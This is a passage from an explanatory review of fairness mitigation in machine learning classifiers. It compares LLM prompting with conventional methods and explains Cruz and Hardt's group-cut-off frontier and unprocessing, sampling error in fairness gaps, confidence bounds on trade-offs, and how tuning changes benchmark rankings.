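Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared eight prompting methods of this kind with eight conventional mitigation methods. They used six tasks from the Adult, Compas and Credit datasets, with GPT-4o-mini as the main language model. They compared the two families' averages on each metric, without using the replacement baseline or Pareto counts.

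The conventional methods had 48% lower SPD, 60% lower EOD and 52% lower AOD than the prompting methods, and their accuracy was 11% higher in relative terms. They were significantly better in 13 of 18 fairness comparisons and 20 of 24 performance comparisons.

Much of the conventional methods' advantage on SPD comes from one task, Compas with race, where their average SPD was 0.116, compared with 0.389 for the prompting methods. Without that task, the advantage would shrink from 48% to about 31%.

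Even a baseline that predicts the same outcome for everyone would have shown how weak the prompting methods were on the Credit data, which records whether credit card customers defaulted. Xiao and colleagues, who used the same dataset, report that 77.9% of the customers did not default. Predicting "no default" for everyone would therefore be 77.9% accurate, with no gap between groups in SPD, EOD or AOD. On both Credit tasks, all eight prompting methods were less accurate, at 62.8% to 72.3%, and still had gaps between groups. They had higher balanced accuracy than the constant prediction, so their predictions had some value, but the constant prediction dominates all eight on a plot of accuracy against SPD.

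Li and colleagues repeated the Adult tests with four stronger models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The conventional methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. All four models are older than today's leading models, which may do better.

Earlier studies had reported more promising results for prompting. Li and colleagues attribute the difference largely to those studies' test sets, which contained equal numbers of people from each group and with each label. When they replaced such a test set with a random sample of the Adult data, the prompting methods' average SPD rose by 138%.

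Balanced test data makes a classifier look fairer because SPD depends on the groups' shares of favourable labels. When those shares differ, even a useful classifier that meets equalized odds has an SPD above zero. Balancing the test set makes the shares equal, so the SPD falls to zero, although the classifier is no fairer. In a random sample of the Adult data, the shares differ again and the SPD rises above zero.

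EOD also rose, by 50%. This argument can't explain that rise, because EOD compares only people who have the favourable label. The small samples may be responsible. A random sample of 512 people from Adult contains fewer than 20 women with high incomes, so a few predictions can create a large gap.

Each prompt also included only 16 labelled examples, very little of the available data. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two small language models, continuing their training on the full training sets for these tasks. Fine-tuning reduced bias and raised accuracy compared with prompting. The fine-tuned models were significantly better than the conventional methods in 9 of 24 performance comparisons but in none of the 18 fairness comparisons. Each fine-tuning run cost about $8 and took just over an hour.

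The fine-tuned models' results varied greatly between tasks. On Adult with sex, GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned without any bias mitigation had an accuracy of 87.1% and an SPD of 0.168. Conventional models without mitigation averaged 84.9% and 0.181, so the language model was better on both axes. On Compas with race, the fine-tuned model was again more accurate, at 67.5% compared with 64.6%, but its SPD was worse, at 0.432 compared with 0.287 for the conventional models.

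## Comparing methods with the best achievable frontier

A mitigation method can beat random replacement and still give up far more accuracy than necessary, so a comparison also needs an estimate of the best trade-off the data allow. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) proposed estimating it by taking the most accurate model available and giving each group its own cut-off. None of the methods they tested achieved a better trade-off. Their result contradicts the view, which Ferrara still held in 2026, that in-processing usually gives the best trade-off because the model learns to be accurate and fair at the same time.

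Cruz and Hardt study equalized odds and measure a classifier's violation of it by the gap in true positive rates or the gap in false positive rates, whichever is larger. For the bank's original model, the gap in true positive rates is larger, so the violation equals the EOD of 0.19.

### Two unequal comparisons

Cruz and Hardt argue that two common mistakes made post-processing look worse than it is. The made-up results below contain both mistakes. Gradient boosting is a learning algorithm that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

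| Classifier | Violation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, post-processed | 0.08 | 81.5% |
| Gradient boosting with a fairness penalty | 0.08 | 83.5% |
| Gradient boosting, post-processed to exact parity | 0.00 | 82.0% |

One mistake is to compare methods built on different base models. The penalised model has the same violation as the post-processed logistic regression and is two points more accurate. But suppose that, before correction, logistic regression was 82.5% accurate and gradient boosting was 86% accurate. The penalised model is then ahead because its base model was more accurate, even though the penalty lowered accuracy by two and a half points and post-processing lowered it by only one.

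The other mistake is to compare methods that leave gaps of different sizes. The penalised model is also 1.5 points more accurate than the post-processed gradient boosting model, but it leaves a gap of 0.08, while the post-processed model leaves none. Neither dominates the other. If post-processing could also leave a gap of 0.08, it might reach 84.6% accuracy and dominate the penalised model.

This mismatch was common because most pre-processing and in-processing methods do not reach exact parity, while researchers usually ran post-processing until it did. A simple search finds the best cut-offs for exact parity, but popular software packages had no equivalent for partial parity.

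### Group cut-offs and ROC curves

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a model's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the cut-off changes. Each group has its own curve. The bank's counts at the four shared cut-offs give these points.

| Cut-off | Men: false positive rate | Men: true positive rate | Women: false positive rate | Women: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
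| 0.9 | 0% | 16.1% | 0% | 9.1% |
| 0.7 | 1.4% | 41.9% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 0.5 | 7.2% | 64.5% | 2.2% | 45.5% |
| 0.3 | 20.3% | 83.9% | 7.9% | 72.7% |

Setting a separate cut-off for each group means choosing one point on each group's curve. Exact equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, but the curves may not meet anywhere useful. Randomising solves this because, by the mixing result, the bank can reach any point on a straight line between two points on a group's curve. It can also reach points below the curve by ignoring some applicants' scores and deciding those cases at random. The points it can reach this way, down to the diagonal where decisions are pure chance, form the group's ROC hull.

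Hardt and colleagues showed that exact equalized odds allows only the combinations of true and false positive rates that lie in the intersection of the groups' hulls. At any false positive rate, the highest available true positive rate is the lowest of the groups' maximums, so the group whose outcomes the model predicts worst limits the true positive rate for every group.

For the bank, the most accurate point in the intersection is the men's point at a cut-off of 0.5, which lies inside the women's hull, below its upper edge. To reach it for both groups, the bank can keep its decisions about men, apply a cut-off of 0.3 to about 88% of the women, and reject nearly all the other women whatever their scores. It then accepts 13.5 women on average instead of 7. The expected number of errors about women rises from 8 to 10.4, and overall accuracy falls from 88.0% to 86.8%. Applying the 0.3 cut-off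 to every woman would avoid some of this loss, because it would find 72.7% of the high-earning women instead of 64.5% with almost the same false positive rate, but the men's curve can't reach that combination of rates.

### The linear programme for a chosen slack

Cruz and Hardt's method for partial parity lets the groups sit at different points, as long as the points are close together. For each group $g$, let $f_g$ and $t_g$ be the false and true positive rates, $N_g$ and $P_g$ the numbers of people with the unfavourable and favourable labels, and $D_g$ the ROC hull. For a slack of $r$, the task is to minimise

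$$\sum_g \left[N_g f_g + P_g(1-t_g)\right]$$

subject to

$$(f_g,t_g)\in D_g, \qquad |f_g-f_h|\leq r, \qquad |t_g-t_h|\leq r \quad \text{for all groups } g,h.$$

The sum counts false positives and false negatives, and a bank can give more weight to whichever error costs it more. Each hull is a polygon, so the objective and all the constraints are linear. This makes the problem a linear programme, which standard software usually solves within a few seconds.

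With the bank's four cut-offs, the solution leaves decisions about men unchanged at every slack.

| Slack | Women: false positive rate | Women: true positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 (original model) | 2.2% | 45.5% | 88.0% |
| 0.10 | 4.1% | 54.5% | 87.7% |
| 0.05 | 5.1% | 59.5% | 87.5% |
| 0 | 7.2% | 64.5% | 86.8% |

Lowering the women's cut-off closes the gap with fewer added errors than raising the men's. Moving the women's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 adds two errors and raises their true positive rate by 27 points. Moving the men's from 0.5 to 0.7 adds three errors and lowers their rate by 23 points. At a slack of 0.05, the bank uses the 0.3 cut-off for about half of the women, chosen at random, and 0.5 for the rest. With finer scores, a single cut-off between 0.3 and 0.5 could give much the same result without random selection.

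Going from a slack of 0.05 to exact parity lowers accuracy more than going from 0.19 to 0.05. A study that requires exact parity of post-processing but allows other methods a slack of 0.05 therefore puts post-processing at a disadvantage.

The table also shows how far the replacement baseline can be from the best trade-off. At a violation of 0.05, random replacement would give the bank 81.4% accuracy. A mitigation method with 83% accuracy at that violation would pass Fairea's test, although group cut-offs on the bank's existing scores would give 87.5%.

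### Unprocessing

The linear programme puts methods at the same slack, but their base models may still differ. Cruz and Hardt address this with unprocessing, which takes a model trained with a fairness constraint and resets its group cut-offs to maximise accuracy, with no limit on the fairness violation. This recovers an unconstrained model from the same scores.

Suppose A is the ordinary gradient boosting model from the earlier example and B is the one with a fairness penalty.

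| Version | Violation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 86.0% |
| A, post-processed to exact parity | 0.00 | 82.0% |
| B | 0.08 | 83.5% |
| B, unprocessed | 0.27 | 85.0% |
| B, post-processed with a slack of 0.08 | 0.08 | 83.8% |
| A, post-processed with a slack of 0.08 | 0.08 | 84.6% |

A is more accurate than B but has a larger violation. Post-processing A to exact parity gives it the smaller violation but makes it less accurate than B. Unprocessing B makes the two comparable, because neither model is then under a constraint. A is one point more accurate in that comparison, so its scores are probably better. Cruz and Hardt hypothesize that the model with the more accurate unconstrained version will also be more accurate at every level of slack, and here A leads by 0.8 points at a slack of 0.08. In the fifth row, B's own scores with well-chosen cut-offs do slightly better than B as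 trained, which separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of the scores.

Unprocessing usually changes an ordinary model little. If the model's scores are accurate probabilities within each group, the most accurate cut-off is already one half for every group. After unprocessing, models trained with fairness constraints on US income data moved to the same area of the plot as ordinary models. The constraints seem to have changed the models' cut-offs more than how well they distinguished high earners from low earners.

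However, unprocessing can only use the information in the scores. If a pre-processing method has deleted a useful feature, no choice of cut-offs will recover the lost information.

### The study of 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt used four ordinary learning algorithms: gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They ran each one alone and with every compatible method from a set of five, which made 20 pairings. The two pre-processing methods were learned fair representations and the correlation remover, which removes the features' correlation with group membership. The three in-processing methods were the exponentiated gradient reduction, a related grid search, and FairGBM, a version of gradient boosting with fairness constraints.

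Five of the six datasets come from the 2018 American Community Survey, and the tasks are to predict income, commuting time, public health coverage, changes of address and employment. Cruz and Hardt ran each of these five tasks twice, once with four racial groups and once with two. The sixth dataset comes from a survey of medical care and adds one more scenario, for a total of 11. The datasets range from 49,000 to 2.3 million people.

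1. Train each of the 20 pairings 50 times with randomly drawn hyperparameters (settings such as the number of trees), which gives 1,000 models.
2. Unprocess all 1,000 on validation data and pick the most accurate, ignoring fairness.
3. Post-process that model's scores with slacks from zero upwards, in steps of 0.01.
4. Plot the results on test data, alongside the 1,000 models as originally trained.

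In all 11 scenarios, post-processing this single model matched or dominated every other model at every level of violation, within 95% confidence intervals. Among the other methods, exponentiated gradient reduction and FairGBM had the best trade-offs. Learned fair representations kept violations small but lost a lot of accuracy.

This is strong evidence about large tabular datasets (those with a row for each person and a column for each feature), but the 11 scenarios are not independent, because ten of them reuse the same five tasks. With two groups, the most accurate model already had a violation below 0.1 on four of those tasks and below 0.01 on two, which left the methods little to correct. On the medical data, the intervals were too wide to rule out a modest advantage for another method.

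Whether post-processing improves on a fairness method also depends on the model it starts from. The frontier comes from the best of 1,000 models, and a user who post-processes a mediocre logistic regression could easily do worse than FairGBM. On three of the five survey tasks with four groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing had itself been produced with a fairness method. That method was the correlation remover for commuting time and employment, and grid search for changes of address, both used with gradient boosting.

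### Why a fairness method can seem to raise accuracy

Some fairness methods had higher test accuracy than ordinary gradient boosting, which is surprising if fairness normally reduces accuracy. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation is one reason. The exponentiated gradient reduction and grid search train many models and took 10 to 100 times as long as the base algorithm. An ordinary model given the same amount of computation might have been as accurate. Post-processing, by contrast, added little to the time needed to train the base model.

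Computation is a weaker explanation for the correlation remover, which took longer than ordinary training but less than ten times as long. Its hyperparameters may have been lucky, since the winner was the best of 1,000 models. Cruz and Hardt also cite research in which fairness constraints improved learning from mislabelled data or made a model more robust to changes in the population.

*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a toolkit for setting group cut-offs, gives another reason. Training usually minimises log loss, which penalises a model for assigning a low probability to the correct label, but the model with the lowest log loss is not always the most accurate. A fairness tool that searches directly for accurate cut-offs can recover some of the missing accuracy, and so appear to reduce the gap without making the model less accurate. A fair comparison also tunes the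 original model's cut-offs for accuracy, as unprocessing does.

### Why good scores are enough, and when they are not

Hardt and colleagues had already given a theoretical reason to expect this result. Suppose the bank knew each applicant's Bayes-optimal score, which is their exact probability of having a high income given all their features and their group. The bank could then imitate any classifier that satisfies equalized odds, however complicated, using only the applicant's score and group. It would draw at random another person with the same score and group, and give the applicant the decision that the classifier would give that person.

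The imitation has the same expected accuracy and the same error rates in each group as the classifier it imitates. Among people with the same group and exact score, the other features don't help predict who has a high income, so swapping one person's features for another's doesn't change either measure on average. A rule that uses only scores and groups can therefore do as well as any fair classifier.

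Real scores are estimates, and the theorem allows for this. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the estimated and the optimal score in the share of people above any cut-off, within any combination of group and label. Post-processing the estimated score then gives an expected loss of at most

$$\text{best possible loss} + 2\sqrt{2}\,d.$$

If $d$ is 0.01, the error rate could still be 2.8 points above the best possible. Mitigation methods often differ by less than that, so although the theorem makes Cruz and Hardt's finding plausible, it can't replace the experiments.

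*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs cases in which post-processing fails badly. In one setting of its general example, half of all people have the favourable label, and the only available predictors are the group, which matches the label 90% of the time, and one other feature, which matches it 80% of the time. A classifier designed only for accuracy uses the group and ignores the feature, so everyone in a group gets the same prediction. Post-processing can then reach equalized odds only by treating everyone alike, which gives 50% accuracy. Using the feature alone would have satisfied equalized odds with 80% accuracy.

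The failure depends on the model returning a yes or no instead of a probability. With exact probabilities, the example looks like this.

| Group | Other feature | Probability of the favourable label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 97% |
| 1 | 0 | 69% |
| 0 | 1 | 31% |
| 0 | 0 | 3% |

A cut-off of 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 0 accepts exactly the people whose other feature is 1, so post-processing finds the fair classifier after all. Woodworth and colleagues' other example shows that probabilities don't always help. A linear model that can use only one of the two inputs again uses group membership, so its scores don't depend on the better feature.

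*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) says it is unclear how often such failures would matter in practice. Cruz and Hardt found none in their 11,000 models and suggest that gradient boosting produces nearly optimal scores on tabular data. The failures are most likely with small datasets, heavily restricted models and systems that return only decisions.

### Images, text and other metrics

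Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. Large neural networks often make no errors on training data of these kinds, and a perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds, so a constraint applied to the training data has nothing to correct. The same thing can happen on tabular data. Delaney and colleagues trained a decision tree on Adult using the exponentiated gradient reduction with default settings. The tree had 100% accuracy and an EOD of 0 on the training data, but 81% accuracy and an EOD of 0.088 on the test data. Choosing a cut-off for each group on separate validation data gave the same test accuracy with an EOD of 0.011.

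They also tested group cut-offs on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, using a second classifier to infer each person's gender. The table shows averages over the labels they classed as gender-dependent. Domain-independent training gives the network a separate output for each group.

| Method | Accuracy | EOD |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 86.7% | 0.264 |
| Adversarial training | 86.1% | 0.250 |
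| Domain-independent training | 85.6% | 0.065 |
| Group cut-offs | 85.8% | 0.039 |

Group cut-offs dominate domain-independent training here. Adversarial training is slightly more accurate but barely reduces the gap. These results fit Cruz and Hardt's finding, although one point per method is not enough to establish a frontier.

The results on text were weaker. For hate speech on Twitter, Delaney and colleagues required an EOD below 0.05 on the validation data, but the cut-offs tuned for accuracy gave an EOD of 0.085 on the test data. Using recorded groups instead of inferred ones did not reliably help across the text experiments. A more likely cause is that the datasets contain few positive examples, which makes the true positive rate hard to estimate.

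*Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) found that in-processing generally worked better than post-processing for detecting toxic comments. Its classifiers used a language model's internal representations of each comment. The post-processing method trained an extra model to adjust the predictions without knowing anyone's group. The experiment therefore didn't test whether setting a separate cut-off for each group would have done better.

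In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed an in-processing and a post-processing method for tasks with any number of labels, neither of which needs the group at decision time. They proved that both methods approach the same best trade-off between accuracy and fairness as the data grow and the estimates improve. Their tests included photographs, but they compared each method only with others of its own kind. When they combined the two methods on tabular data, the result usually fell between those of the separate methods, as one would expect if both were already close to the same limit.

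*Where to Intervene?* (2026) trained models on artificial tabular data designed to protect the privacy of the people in the original records. Post-processing also gave the largest reductions in SPD and EOD there, but the advantage depended on the procedure. Reject-option classification was consistent, while calibrated equalized odds varied more than any other post-processing method.

The best rule can take a different form for other fairness metrics. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) summarises known results showing that group-specific cut-offs are optimal for statistical parity and for equal true positive rates. For equal precision, the optimal rule may set an upper score limit for one group, accepting people with low scores and rejecting those with high ones. A bank could hardly defend such a rule to its applicants, even if it lay on the frontier.

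### When the group is unavailable at decision time

To use group cut-offs, the bank must know each applicant's sex when it decides. Defrance and colleagues say this is often infeasible, and *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* calls it infeasible for classifiers built on language models. Delaney and colleagues describe group cut-offs as a form of positive discrimination and warn that legal or ethical reasons may rule them out in many settings.

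A bank that can't use sex at decision time faces a lower frontier. With a shared cut-off of 0.9, its violation is 0.07 and its accuracy is 82.0%. Group cut-offs that allow the same violation would give 87.6%. A method that reached 85% without using sex would be well below Cruz and Hardt's frontier, yet it could be the bank's best option. The exponentiated gradient reduction doesn't need to know a person's group when it makes predictions, so plotting it against group cut-offs compares methods with different access to information.

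One way round the problem is to estimate the group. For statistical parity between two groups, the optimal rule from Zhang, Li and colleagues' paper simplifies to accepting an applicant when

$$s(x) + c\,[p(x)-w] > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Here $s(x)$ is the estimated probability of a high income, $p(x)$ is the estimated probability that the applicant is a woman, $w$ is the share of women among all applicants, and $c$ is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. Applicants whose features are more typical of women get a larger adjustment. If the features predict sex almost perfectly, the rule behaves almost like separate cut-offs for women and men. If they carry no information about sex, $p(x)$ equals $w$ for everyone and the correction disappears.

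Xian and colleagues tested classifiers built on language models' predictions, with and without the predicted demographic group. Leaving out the group made the trade-off between accuracy and fairness worse in nearly all cases. Compas was an exception, probably because the predictions identified race with a balanced accuracy of only 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Estimating people's group removes the need to ask them for it, but the legal and ethical objection to using it may remain. Delaney and colleagues can merge the outcome classifier and the group classifier into a single network that takes no group label as input. The network still changes people's scores according to the group they appear to belong to.

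### Matching methods before comparing them

Defrance and colleagues designed ABCFair to account for differences like these. They match methods on the fairness definition, the stage at which each method acts, how it represents groups, and the kind of output it produces. They also use neural networks throughout, which limits differences between base models.

The stage at which a method intervenes determines who can use it. A company that buys a finished classifier can't reweigh the training data, and an organisation that publishes data can't control the cut-offs that others will use. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) found that in-processing had better trade-off curves than its own pre-processing method, but pointed out that pre-processing lets a data publisher act before releasing the data. A publisher that doesn't train the classifier can't achieve the trade-offs on the in-processing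 curve, though whoever does train it could.

A study can compare two groups, such as men and women, or define groups by several attributes. With several attributes, it can check each one separately (a "parallel" format) or check every combination (an intersectional format). Suppose a model accepts 20% of white men and of Black women but 10% of white women and of Black men, and the four groups are the same size. Men, women, Black applicants and white applicants then all have acceptance rates of 15%. The gap is therefore zero in the parallel format but 10 percentage points in the intersectional format. If a study uses the parallel format for one method and the intersectional format for another, the difference between their fairness violations means very little.

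The ranking of methods can reverse depending on whether a system returns yes-or-no decisions (hard outputs) or soft scores for a person to consult. In Defrance and colleagues' public health coverage test, Cruz and Hardt's software for group-specific thresholding met the strictest limit with hard outputs. With soft scores, its AUC was only 68% to 70%, compared with 81.2% for the unmitigated model. Fairret KL-projection, a training penalty, kept an AUC of 81.2% at every limit with soft scores but could not meet the strictest limit with hard outputs.

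Much of the drop in AUC probably comes from treating hard decisions as scores. Everyone the model accepts then has the same score, so the ranking among them is lost, and the AUC equals the balanced accuracy of the decisions. A hospital that shows doctors a risk score would have good reason to choose the training penalty, while group cut-offs would make more sense for a bank that automatically accepts or rejects applicants and is allowed to use their group to do so.

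## How sampling error, random seeds, tuning and datasets change the ranking

Even when two methods share a base model and use the same information, one can appear above the other on the plot by luck. Changing the sample of test applicants, the random seed or a training setting moves the points, sometimes by more than the distance between the methods.

### How far a gap can move by chance

Suppose a test set contains 100 women and 400 men with high incomes, and the model's long-run true positive rate is 60% for both. The true gap is zero, but the measured gap varies from sample to sample. Its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is

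$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{100}+\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{400}} = 0.055.$$

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 11 percentage points. Most of it comes from the smaller group, so with 4,000 men instead of 400, the margin would still be almost 10 points.

Taking the absolute value of the gap biases the measured EOD upward, as it did for the coin-flip baseline. Here, a model with no true gap has an average measured EOD of about 0.04, or 4 points. When the true gap is 10 points, the bias nearly disappears because the sign of the measured gap rarely flips. A method that completely closed a 10-point gap would therefore appear, on average, to close less than 6 points of it. Averaging the signed gaps over many test samples before taking the absolute value removes most of the bias.

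Accuracy varies less than EOD because it uses everyone in the test set. A test set with 30% of the Adult data has about 14,650 people, of whom roughly 500 are women with high incomes. The margin of error is then about 0.6 points for an accuracy of 85% and between 4 and 5 points for EOD. On German Credit, 30% is only 300 people, and even accuracy has a margin of about 5 points.

These margins apply to one model. When two models are tested on the same people, some of the sampling error cancels, because the difference in their accuracy depends only on the people they classify differently. If they disagree about 10% of the 300 people in the German Credit example, the margin on the difference is still about 3.6 points, so a one-point lead on a single split of that dataset is very weak evidence that one model is more accurate.

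### A method that does nothing

Suppose a "mitigation method" returns the original model unchanged. A researcher trains it on many random splits and compares each run with the original model's average, as Chen and colleagues did when they counted the results in each region. Each run's accuracy and fairness gap will be slightly above or below average. If these errors are symmetric and independent, about a quarter of the runs will land in each quadrant around the original model.

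In the earlier Adult example, the replacement baseline loses about 0.3 points of accuracy for every 0.006 reduction in SPD. These amounts are close to the standard errors of accuracy and SPD on a 30% test set from Adult. If both axes are scaled by their standard errors, the baseline therefore roughly halves the quadrant where both accuracy and the gap fall.

| Region | Expected share for a method that does nothing |
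|---|---|
| Win-win | 25% |
| Good trade-off | about 13% |
| Poor trade-off | about 12% |
| Inverted trade-off | 25% |
| Lose-lose | 25% |

A useless method would therefore beat the baseline in about 38% of cases. These shares are approximate, because accuracy and the gap are measured on the same test people, but they are a better reference point than zero. In the comparison of 17 methods, reweighing's 77% is well above 38%. The weighted version of calibrated equalized odds is well below it at 13%, so it probably made results worse. The overall lose-lose share in that study was 25%, the same as for a useless method, so this figure alone is weak evidence that mitigation usually makes models worse.

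Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing each run with an original model trained on the same split with the same seed. The do-nothing method then matches the original exactly. They can also average a method's runs before assigning it to a region, although small differences between averages still need a margin of error.

### Retraining the same model

Retraining adds another source of variation, because a different training sample or random seed produces a different model. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as a neural network's starting weights. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured the effect of the training sample. They drew 101 random samples from each training set, trained a model on each sample, and tested all 101 models on the same people. They repeated this on ten splits.

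For logistic regression on Compas, the average false positive rate was 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white defendants, a gap of 2.1 points with a standard deviation of 1.8. Individual models had very different error rates for the two groups, so a study that trained only a few of them could have reported a large gap or almost none. Cooper and colleagues found that error rates were close to equal on most benchmarks before any mitigation. Adult was one of two exceptions. The pattern also held in 244,107 mortgage records from New York, where the gap in false negative rates between ethnic groups was 0.7 points for random forests, so small datasets don't fully explain the result.

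Cooper and colleagues conclude that mitigation methods are often unnecessary on these benchmarks. This is too broad, because equal error rates can coexist with very unequal acceptance rates. In Li and colleagues' tests on Compas with race as the protected attribute, conventional models without mitigation had an average gap in acceptance rates (SPD) of 0.287. Cooper and colleagues also point out that no individual model necessarily achieves the average gap. This matters to a bank that uses a single model, since a small average can hide models that favour men and others that favour women. They suggest letting the 101 models vote and making no prediction when the vote is too close. With random forests on Compas, this would leave almost half of the cases undecided at the threshold they use.

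Their gaps may also be larger than they look. Their definition of the false negative rate is the share of people with the favourable label whom the model rejects. On Adult, their random forests have rates of 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men, and an overall error of 17%. With so few high earners rejected, a 17% error would require the forests to accept nearly a fifth of all low earners, which is unlikely for models trained to be accurate. The rates make more sense as shares of all women and all men rather than of high earners only. If the Compas figures use the same scale, the gap among defendants who did not reoffend would be about 4 points or more instead of 2.

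Mitigation methods themselves are sensitive to the sample. In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) found that the methods' results tended to vary with the split between training and test data, and concluded that they might be more brittle than researchers had thought.

A significance test on a single split has the same weakness. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if there were no real difference, can change greatly from one split to the next. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) borrows the term "p-value lottery" for this. It recommends repeating the test on many splits and claiming an effect only if the median p-value is below half the usual threshold (0.025 instead of 0.05).

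Halving the threshold keeps the risk of a false alarm at or below 5%. If there is no real effect, each split has a 2.5% chance of a p-value under 0.025, so on average 2.5% of the splits will have one. The median can be under 0.025 only if at least half of the p-values are. That can happen at most 5% of the time, because otherwise the average share would exceed 2.5%. This holds even though the splits overlap. The median is also harder to manipulate than the p-value from a single split. With a threshold of 0.05, a researcher who could draw 20 independent splits and report the best would have a 64% chance of finding a false "significant" effect.

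### Confidence bounds for the best trade-off

Sampling error also affects estimates of the best achievable frontier. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) split 2,000 people from Compas into two random halves and drew the same model's trade-off curve on each. For accuracies between 62% and 66%, one curve looked clearly worse than the other.

They define the best trade-off as the smallest violation that any model can reach at a required accuracy $\psi$:

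$$\tau^*(\psi) = \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \Phi(h) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{acc}(h)\geq\psi.$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is a class of models, such as neural networks, and $\Phi(h)$ is the fairness violation of model $h$. Accuracy and violation are defined over the whole population, so a finite dataset can only bound the curve.

#### One model for every penalty weight

Taufiq and colleagues train one model that takes the penalty weight $\lambda$ as an extra input, instead of training a separate model for each $\lambda$. For each batch of training examples, they draw a random $\lambda$ and adjust the model to reduce its prediction loss plus $\lambda$ times its unfairness. After training, the user enters a value of $\lambda$ and gets the corresponding classifier. Training the single model took about 105 minutes on average, while ordinary penalties took 40 runs of about 100 minutes each.

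On Adult and Compas, the model is a logistic regression whose score is scaled and shifted by amounts that depend on $\lambda$. As long as the scaling factor is positive, changing $\lambda$ has the same effect on decisions as moving a shared cut-off. The estimated frontier on these two datasets is therefore much like the shared cut-off curve from earlier, except that the scores come from training with a fairness penalty. Group-specific cut-offs might do better, so matching this frontier is a fairly modest requirement for a method.

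#### The upper and lower bounds

The upper bound needs no assumption about how good the model is. Suppose one of its classifiers has a measured accuracy of 84% and an SPD of 0.06 on people held back from training. Allowing for sampling error, the researchers are 97.5% confident that its true accuracy is at least 81%, and 97.5% confident that its true SPD is at most 0.09, so they can be at least 95% confident of both. If both are true, the best possible SPD at 81% accuracy is at most 0.09, because this classifier already achieves that. A method with 80% accuracy and an SPD of 0.15 is then worse than it needs to be. If the classifier were badly trained, the bound would still be valid, but fewer poor methods would exceed it.

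A lower bound is harder, because it has to rule out better models that nobody has trained. The researchers might be confident that this classifier's SPD is at least 0.03, but another model with the same accuracy could reach 0.01. The bound therefore includes the unknown shortfall $\Delta(h)$, the difference between the classifier's violation and the smallest possible one at its accuracy:

$$\tau^*(U_{\text{acc}}) \geq L_{\text{fair}} - \Delta(h),$$

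where $U_{\text{acc}}$ is the upper bound on the classifier's accuracy and $L_{\text{fair}}$ is the lower bound on its violation.

Taufiq and colleagues estimate the shortfall by training two more models with ordinary penalties and finding the largest amount by which either one beats the original. The check is sensible, but a third model might do better. They also prove that the shortfall shrinks as the training data grow, but the proof applies to a model that directly minimises the measured violation at a given accuracy, and their own model minimises a smoother substitute. In one set of results for Compas, 80% of the separately trained models beat the lower bound even after the adjustment. The 80% figure may be a misprint, since another way of calculating the bounds gave 10%.

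#### Which methods fell short

The experiments covered Adult, Compas, a set of celebrity photographs and a set of online comments, each with three fairness metrics. The table gives the share of each method's results that were worse than the upper bound allows. The last column also accounts for sampling error in the method's own result, by counting it as suboptimal only if its best plausible accuracy and fairness violation are still worse than the bound allows.

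| Method | Suboptimal as measured | Suboptimal after allowing for the method's own error |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45% | 20% |
| Randomised threshold post-processing | 35% | 23% |
| Reductions | 21% | 18% |
| Kernel-density penalty | 3% | 0% |

The kernel-density method, which penalises a smooth estimate of the gap between groups, was rarely suboptimal on either count. More than half of the adversarial failures disappear in the last column, so sampling error could explain many of them.

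The averages also hide large differences between datasets. For statistical parity, all of the adversarial results on Adult were suboptimal, but none on Compas were. Dataset size may explain part of this difference. Taufiq and colleagues calculated the bounds from a tenth of each dataset, which is nearly 4,900 people on Adult but only about 600 on Compas, where the bounds are too wide to detect anything but large failures.

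The ranking of adversarial training and reductions is especially doubtful. Reductions look better in the summary but worse on Compas and Adult, the only datasets with detailed results for both methods. Reductions were suboptimal 17% to 30% of the time on Compas and 83% to 90% of the time on Adult. Their unweighted average across the two datasets is about 55%, compared with 38% for adversarial training on the same datasets and 21% for reductions in the summary.

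### Tuning can change the winner

The Fair Fairness Benchmark (*FFB*, 2023) was intended to make comparisons of in-processing methods more consistent. It standardises data preparation and the proportions of training and test data, because small variations in either can change the results. In *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024), Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues objected that the benchmark also uses a single training setting, which may suit some methods better than others.

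They tested seven of the benchmark's methods on its tabular datasets with seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and network architecture. The batch size is the number of examples the network processes before each update, and the learning rate controls the size of the update. They also varied the random seed and ran each method at three strengths.

The benchmark had found that HSIC, which penalises statistical dependence between a model's predictions and people's groups, gave the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. On the Adult dataset, HSIC beat the other methods in the benchmark's own setting, but the prejudice remover and a direct penalty on the acceptance-rate gap matched or beat it in other settings. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well failed to converge. In that setting, adversarial training and LAFTR, which uses an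 adversary to learn new features, gave good fairness scores, although neither had stood out before.

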